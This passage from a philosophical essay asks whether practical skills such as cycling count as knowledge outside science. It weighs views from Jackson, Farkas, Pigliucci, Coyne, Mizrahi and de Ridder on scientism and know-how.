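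Jackson eventually decided that his argument failed. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasoned that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, since light from the tomato affects her eyes and brain, leaving a memory trace. He held that our opinions shouldn't go beyond what we need to explain how we came to hold them, so we have no good reason to think that Mary learned anything nonphysical about the world.

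Jackson's earlier position is open to a strong objection. In 1982 he argued that the felt qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. If that were true, Mary would have said "So that's what red is like!" even if red had looked like nothing to her, so her words would be poor evidence that she had discovered such a quality.

Jackson also tried to explain why the argument had seemed so convincing. Finding out how things are related usually takes work. To learn that a drug slows a disease, for example, you have to collect evidence from many places. Jackson now thinks that seeing red gives us this kind of information about what is happening inside us, but all at once and without effort. Seeing red therefore feels like discovering a simple quality that physics has missed.

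Jackson's account of what happens to Mary, unlike the points above, depends on a theory of know-how. He now agrees with Lewis and Nemirow that she gains abilities, and he rejects the suggestion that she learns an old fact in a new way. Cath points out that Jackson can hold both views only if know-how is not knowledge of facts. If it is, as intellectualists believe, Jackson must either accept that Mary knows an old fact in a new way or stop saying that she learns how to do anything.

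## Does practical skill refute the claim about science?

Mary's story counts against science only if she learns a new fact when she sees red, and philosophers still disagree about that. Cycling provides a simpler argument. Massimo Pigliucci, who moved from evolutionary biology to the philosophy of science, denies in Figs in Winter's *Against scientism* (2024), an essay in his newsletter, that scientific knowledge is the only kind. His examples of other knowledge include knowing how to ride a bicycle and how to get around on the New York subway. He doesn't spell out an argument about cycling, but it presumably goes like this:

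1. People know how to ride bicycles.
2. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowledge.
3. Science does not supply this knowledge.
4. So science is not the only source of knowledge.

If steps 1 to 3 are true, this one example refutes strong scientism but not weak scientism, which allows other sources of knowledge. Nobody doubts step 1, so the argument depends on whether a skill is knowledge and on what it would mean for science to supply one.

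### Reliable informants and reliable performers

English may be a poor guide to whether step 2 repeats step 1, although both steps contain the word "know". Japanese speakers use their word for "can" to describe a swimmer's skill, whereas Hungarian has a single verb, *tud*, for both "know" and "can", as Farkas (2018) points out in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality*. People also use "know" very broadly. Farkas quotes a headline according to which an ant knows how to treat its own fungal infections.

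Farkas therefore looks for a reason to call skill "knowledge" that doesn't depend on anybody's vocabulary. Since Plato and Aristotle, philosophers have prized knowledge as an achievement that is peculiar to mature human beings, valued for its own sake, and connected in some way with reasons. Their standard example is possessing a truth. Farkas proposes that a reliable ability to do something is also an achievement of this sort, though it doesn't aim at truth, provided that the person developed or refined it by reflecting on how to succeed.

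The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that we call people knowers to identify them as good sources of information. Farkas thinks it is just as useful to identify people who reliably succeed at something. If you want to find the station, you look for a reliable informant, and if you want to fly to Turin, you look for a reliable pilot. We judge the informant by whether what she tells us is true, but the pilot's ability is neither true nor false, so we judge it by whether she regularly lands the plane.

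If reliable ability were enough for practical knowledge, raising a finger, a beaver's swimming, and a circus bear's cycling would all count. Farkas says that people, unlike bears, usually learn by attending to their movements, keeping their goal in mind, and noticing what works. They can later stop thinking about it, so Anna's cycling can be practical knowledge even though she now rides automatically. Charlie, who changed a light bulb by following instructions that were right by accident, at first has only a reliable ability. Farkas would credit him with practical knowledge once he has used the instructions often enough to see for himself that they work.

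This is a good reason to accept step 2, but requiring reflection has odd results. Children learn their first language with very little reflection, while an adult may struggle consciously with a second language for years. On Farkas's account, the adult's halting Hungarian could be a better example of practical knowledge than a native speaker's fluency. It is also unclear how much a four-year-old reflects on her first bicycle ride, or how we would show that a bear doesn't. Farkas could answer that the proposal is meant to identify one important achievement, not to cover everything we call know-how. The argument about science needs only one example, and Anna probably qualifies if she paid any attention to what she was doing when she learned.

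### Only what can be true or false

A defender of science can still insist that all knowledge is knowledge of truths. Jerry Coyne takes this line about the arts in *Andrew Sullivan bashes scientism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), where he says that being moved by Monet is a way of feeling, not a way of knowing. He keeps asking people who believe in other ways of knowing to name a question about the world that those ways have answered.

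This restriction has some merit. If two people disagree about whether a drug works, at least one is wrong, and we need a way to find out who. Scientists are unusually good at that. Skills don't conflict in the same way. Two cyclists may take a corner differently and both stay upright, without either being mistaken. If we care about sources of knowledge because we want to settle disagreements, it makes sense to leave skills out.

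But this makes scientism a narrower claim. If only truths count as knowledge, then "all knowledge comes from science" means only that all true factual claims come from science. Someone who restricts the word this way avoids the counterexample, but can no longer say that everything people ordinarily call knowledge comes from science. They also need another word for what Anna has and Ben lacks.

### Four ways to supply a skill

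Step 3 was the claim that science does not supply the skill of riding a bicycle. "Supply" could mean explain, describe, improve, or give to somebody.

Scientists can explain why a skill works, which people hardly ever learn from practice alone. Engineers, for example, worked out why steering into a fall helps keep a bicycle upright. Scientists can also describe skills. Cameras and sensors record Anna's movements far more accurately than she can report them, and none of the earlier arguments showed that a complete description is impossible. Explanations and descriptions are true or false, so even philosophers who think know-how isn't knowledge of facts can leave both to science.

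Research can also improve a skill. Early in the twentieth century, the American building contractor Frank Gilbreth studied how bricklayers moved. According to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who promoted "scientific management", Gilbreth reduced the number of movements per brick from eighteen to five. He used an adjustable scaffold so the men didn't have to bend down for every brick, and had labourers sort the bricks beforehand so the bricklayers didn't have to turn them over to find the best side. On one factory wall his men each laid 350 bricks an hour, while the local average with the old methods was 120.

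Taylor was an enthusiast, and Gilbreth had chosen his workmen, so these figures may exaggerate the gain. Some of it came from the scaffold, not from the men's skill. But bricklayers had been practising for thousands of years without finding this way of working, so it is a fair example of what systematic study can add to experience. Taylor also mentions that the men laid 350 bricks an hour only after they had become skilful in the new method, so they still had to practise after Gilbreth had found out how they ought to move.

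Scientists improve their own skills in the same way. Boudry mentions that medical researchers adopted the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor researchers know who gets the real drug, after learning about the placebo effect and people's tendency to see what they expect.

Written instructions are sometimes enough to give somebody a skill. Farkas learned from the internet how to change a bulb in a recessed ceiling light, but it helped that she could already keep her balance and tell left from right. An instruction gives you a new skill if you already have the abilities you need to carry it out, but cycling is not a combination of abilities that most beginners already have. A complete theory of cycling would therefore not make Ben a cyclist.

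But laboratories do teach skills. In *Why plumbing ain't science*, Pigliucci (2010) describes them as the modern equivalent of Renaissance workshops, where novices learn from masters how to set up an experiment or analyse a mass of data. The British physicists who copied the Canadian laser learned how to do so from other physicists, not from articles. If "science" includes the training of scientists, then it does supply some skills, though not cycling, and it teaches them the way a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle.

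In the story that researchers told English and Japanese speakers, a surgeon made Ken a good singer while he slept. If neuroscientists could do the same for cycling, Ben might wake up able to ride. Step 3 would then be false in every sense, at least if what Ben received was knowledge. Farkas would presumably say it wasn't, because Ben did nothing to develop the ability. For now nobody can do this, and step 3 is true if "supply" means giving the skill of cycling to a person who lacks it.

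Step 4 also depends on this sense. A source of knowledge is where people get it, and Anna didn't get hers from engineers. But many people who admire science mean instead that scientists could study everything about a skill. The argument doesn't bear on that belief, because scientists can study every detail of how Anna rides even though she didn't get her ability from them.

### If Anna knows a fact

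If know-how is not knowledge of facts, the argument threatens only the claim that all knowledge comes from science. If the intellectualists are right, Anna learned a fact on the road, and the argument also threatens the claim about facts, at least if that claim means that people learn facts only through science. But it may mean that scientists could discover any fact that anyone can discover. Boudry's version is close to this, since he says that if a factual question has an answer we can discover, we can discover it by methods continuous with those of science. Anna's fact doesn't refute that, because a physiologist could film her, work out which way of riding she uses, and confirm that it is a way for her to ride.

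On Stanley and Williamson's original view, the physiologist knows the same fact as Anna but doesn't grasp it practically. Science could therefore supply the whole fact without supplying the skill, which helps a defender of the claim about facts.

Stanley's 2011 version, on which Anna and the physiologist know different propositions, is less helpful to defenders of the claim about science. If he is right, there are truths about cycling that nobody can know without grasping them as a cyclist does. The physiologist could describe Anna's riding at great length and still not know these truths. To know them, the physiologist would have to learn to ride, so the claim would then depend on whether learning to ride counts as scientific inquiry.

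It may seem strange that a technical point about propositions decides whether some facts are out of scientists' reach. One could therefore doubt that the point matters much. Whichever version is right, the physiologist can learn the same things about Anna and lacks the same ability.

### Is practice a kind of science?

Boudry and Coyne might treat Anna's practice as they treat the plumber's search for a leak, as a simpler form of what scientists do. Boudry adds that a plumber who used a dowsing rod or magic crystals really would be using a different method, and a useless one. Coyne traces the empirical way of knowing back long before the seventeenth century. His example is that hunter-gatherers discovered by trial and error that cinchona bark treats malaria. He may have the history wrong, since malaria probably reached the Americas with Europeans, but people certainly discovered some remedies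 this way.

Someone learning to ride also seems to proceed by trial and error. She turns the handlebars too far, falls, and turns them less the next time. If all sensible trial and error is science in the broad sense, then science does supply Anna's skill, and step 3 is false.

The unconscious adjustment in the cursor experiments raises a difficulty for this answer. People who adjust this way are not testing a hypothesis, or at least not one of their own. If this counts as a scientific method, the circus bear probably uses it too. If it doesn't, part of what makes people skilful comes from something other than the methods of science. Boudry could say that unconscious adjustment is a way of getting better at things and not a way of knowing. But people who think that skill is knowledge will reply that in Anna's case getting better at riding *was* coming to know how.

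Pigliucci relies on a similar point in *Are There 'Other' Ways of Knowing?*, which he wrote after a public discussion with Daniel Dennett and the physicist Lawrence Krauss. All three had dismissed the idea of other ways of knowing as nonsense, and Pigliucci decided they had been too quick. A footballer who sees how to curve a ball past the goalkeeper, or a chess master who sees the move that will save him, may be able to explain it afterwards. But in the moment he acts on intuition, by which Pigliucci means fast, unconscious processing of information, rather than on systematic observation or experiment. He uses his knowledge unscientifically, but this doesn't show that he acquired it unscientifically. The footballer, for example, may have built up his intuition by watching where thousands of earlier shots went.

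Pigliucci's case against calling practice "science" is stronger. If using reason and evidence were enough to make something science, people would be doing science whenever they crossed the road at a green light, and so would our ancestors in the Pleistocene. He thinks science differs from everyday reasoning in its far more refined methods, its history, and its social organisation. Someone alone on a desert island could make discoveries, but Pigliucci wouldn't call it science because nobody else would be there to check them. By this standard, a child teaching herself to ride in an empty car park isn't doing science either, however sensibly she goes about it.

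As in the exchange with Kitcher, Coyne was willing to accept a narrower definition of science in Why Evolution Is True's *Massimo Pigliucci goes after “scientism” for the umpteenth time* (2019). He says he will go along with Pigliucci's, so long as people realise that his own quarrel was with things like theology and revelation. Skill is a counterexample to the claim that all knowledge comes from science in Pigliucci's sense, but hardly to Coyne's claim that experience and reason are our only ways of finding out truths about the world, because cyclists learn from experience.

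### Only academic knowledge

Moti Mizrahi avoids the counterexample differently. He defends only weak scientism, so he accepts that there is knowledge outside science. But skill might still be a problem for him, because one of his standards for good knowledge is instrumental success, which is roughly whether it lets us get things done. His critic Bernard Wills asked how anyone could show that science has been more successful by that standard, when craft knowledge has had a head start of about three million years.

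Mizrahi, in *Weak Scientism Defended Once More*, replies that the head start is irrelevant, because weak scientism is a claim about the research that academic fields produce. Cycling isn't an academic field, so Anna's case isn't relevant to the claim. He asks instead whether physics and psychology do better than philosophy and literary studies. By his count, physics produced on average 54,000 more publications a year than either literature or philosophy between 1999 and 2017.

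Pointing to a skill cannot refute this version of weak scientism, but this version no longer answers the question of where our knowledge comes from. If we measured skill by publications, most midwives and carpenters would count as knowing nothing. Brown (2018), in *Defending Some Objections to Moti Mizrahi’s Arguments for Weak Scientism*, makes a similar complaint about philosophy, since Socrates published nothing and people can gain philosophical knowledge in conversation. Brown thinks that Mizrahi begs the question by defining knowledge as something measurable in this way. Mizrahi answers that both sides of the debate about scientism treat knowledge as the work of academic fields, and that Brown is talking about personal knowledge instead.

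Mizrahi doesn't always keep to the restriction himself. In *More in Defense of Weak Scientism* (2018), he imagines a parent deciding whether to have a child vaccinated. The parent has the results of clinical trials and has heard stories about children who showed signs of autism after a vaccination. Mizrahi says that if weak scientism is true, the parent should give more weight to the trials. This is excellent advice, but the stories aren't the product of any academic field. Weak scientism supports the advice only if we compare science with what people pick up in ordinary life, and that makes craft knowledge relevant again.

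He could make the wider comparison question by question. Trials are better than stories for finding out whether a vaccine is safe, because they compare vaccinated children with similar unvaccinated children. A year with an experienced midwife is better than any number of trials for learning to deliver a baby, although trials may show that one of her habits is dangerous.

Mizrahi also distinguishes producing knowledge from sharing it. When Brown suggested in an earlier exchange that philosophers contribute by teaching, Mizrahi answered in *In Defense of Weak Scientism* that teaching only passes on knowledge, and that the debate is about which fields produce it. This distinction works well for facts, because once someone has discovered the boiling point of ethanol, everyone else can read it in a table. It works less well for skills, because each learner has to develop them again. A child learning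 to ride a bicycle has to do this even though she discovers nothing new to the world.

### Scientific knowledge as a special kind

Mizrahi limits the kind of knowledge he is comparing. In *Kinds of Knowledge, Limits of Science*, de Ridder (2018) argues that because scientific knowledge is distinctive, it must leave some things out.

On de Ridder's first account, scientific knowledge is high-grade knowledge. You can know that a cat is on the mat by seeing it in good light, even if you have never thought about whether your eyes are reliable. Scientists also need to know what their conclusions rest on and why their methods can be trusted, which is why they care so much about the design of experiments. De Ridder takes this distinction from Ernest Sosa, whose work Farkas also uses. But Farkas requires reflection only while a person is developing a skill, whereas de Ridder requires scientists to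 keep some grasp of the grounds for their conclusions.

The second account comes from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. He thinks that scientists make the world into an object of study by deciding in advance which quantities to record, and that these quantities must not depend on who records them. An object's length in metres qualifies, but how heavy it feels to one researcher does not.

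From these two accounts de Ridder derives seven things that we can't know scientifically:

- events so distant that no light or other signal from them can reach us
- matters too complicated for human brains
- basic beliefs that have no further grounds, such as a simple memory of having lived in Rotterdam in 1999
- the reliability of our senses and memory, because we would have to use them to check them
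- most recently published findings, because researchers will eventually reject so many of them
- anything that the current vocabulary of a science can't express
- what experiences are like for the person who has them

Some of these are weak evidence against scientism, the view that only science gives us knowledge. We can't learn about the most distant events by any other means either, and new findings that are too uncertain to count as scientific knowledge are presumably too uncertain to count as any other kind. De Ridder concedes that the limits of science might simply be the limits of knowledge, and that refuting scientism requires showing that people know something beyond them. He thinks this plausible for four of the seven, including memories and experiences, but doesn't argue for it.

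Skill isn't on his list, but it may be a better example than anything on it. De Ridder says that know-how can remain wholly implicit, and that you typically can't know how to ride a bicycle if you have never ridden one. Anna can't say what her success depends on, so her skill isn't high-grade knowledge. Yet she plainly has the skill, whereas nobody knows about events whose light can't reach us. Studying mechanics would give her scientific knowledge *about* cycling, which might even help her ride better, but she could already ride without it.

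Van Fraassen's account excludes less of what matters for skill. De Ridder includes playing volleyball among the experiences too rich for standard measurements to capture, and a cyclist's feeling that she is about to fall may be another. But a physiologist can measure the lean that causes the feeling and the movement that follows it. The measurements leave out what riding is like for Anna, which is the same sort of thing that Mary's lessons left out.

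Boudry could object that de Ridder's standard for science is arbitrary, because the plumber who dried both pipes and waited also knows what his conclusion rests on and why the test was a good one. If that is enough for high-grade knowledge, de Ridder hasn't separated scientists from sensible plumbers. But he has separated both from Anna. The plumber can defend his claim about the leak by telling a doubtful customer what he did and saw, while Anna has to get on the bicycle to show a doubter that she can ride.
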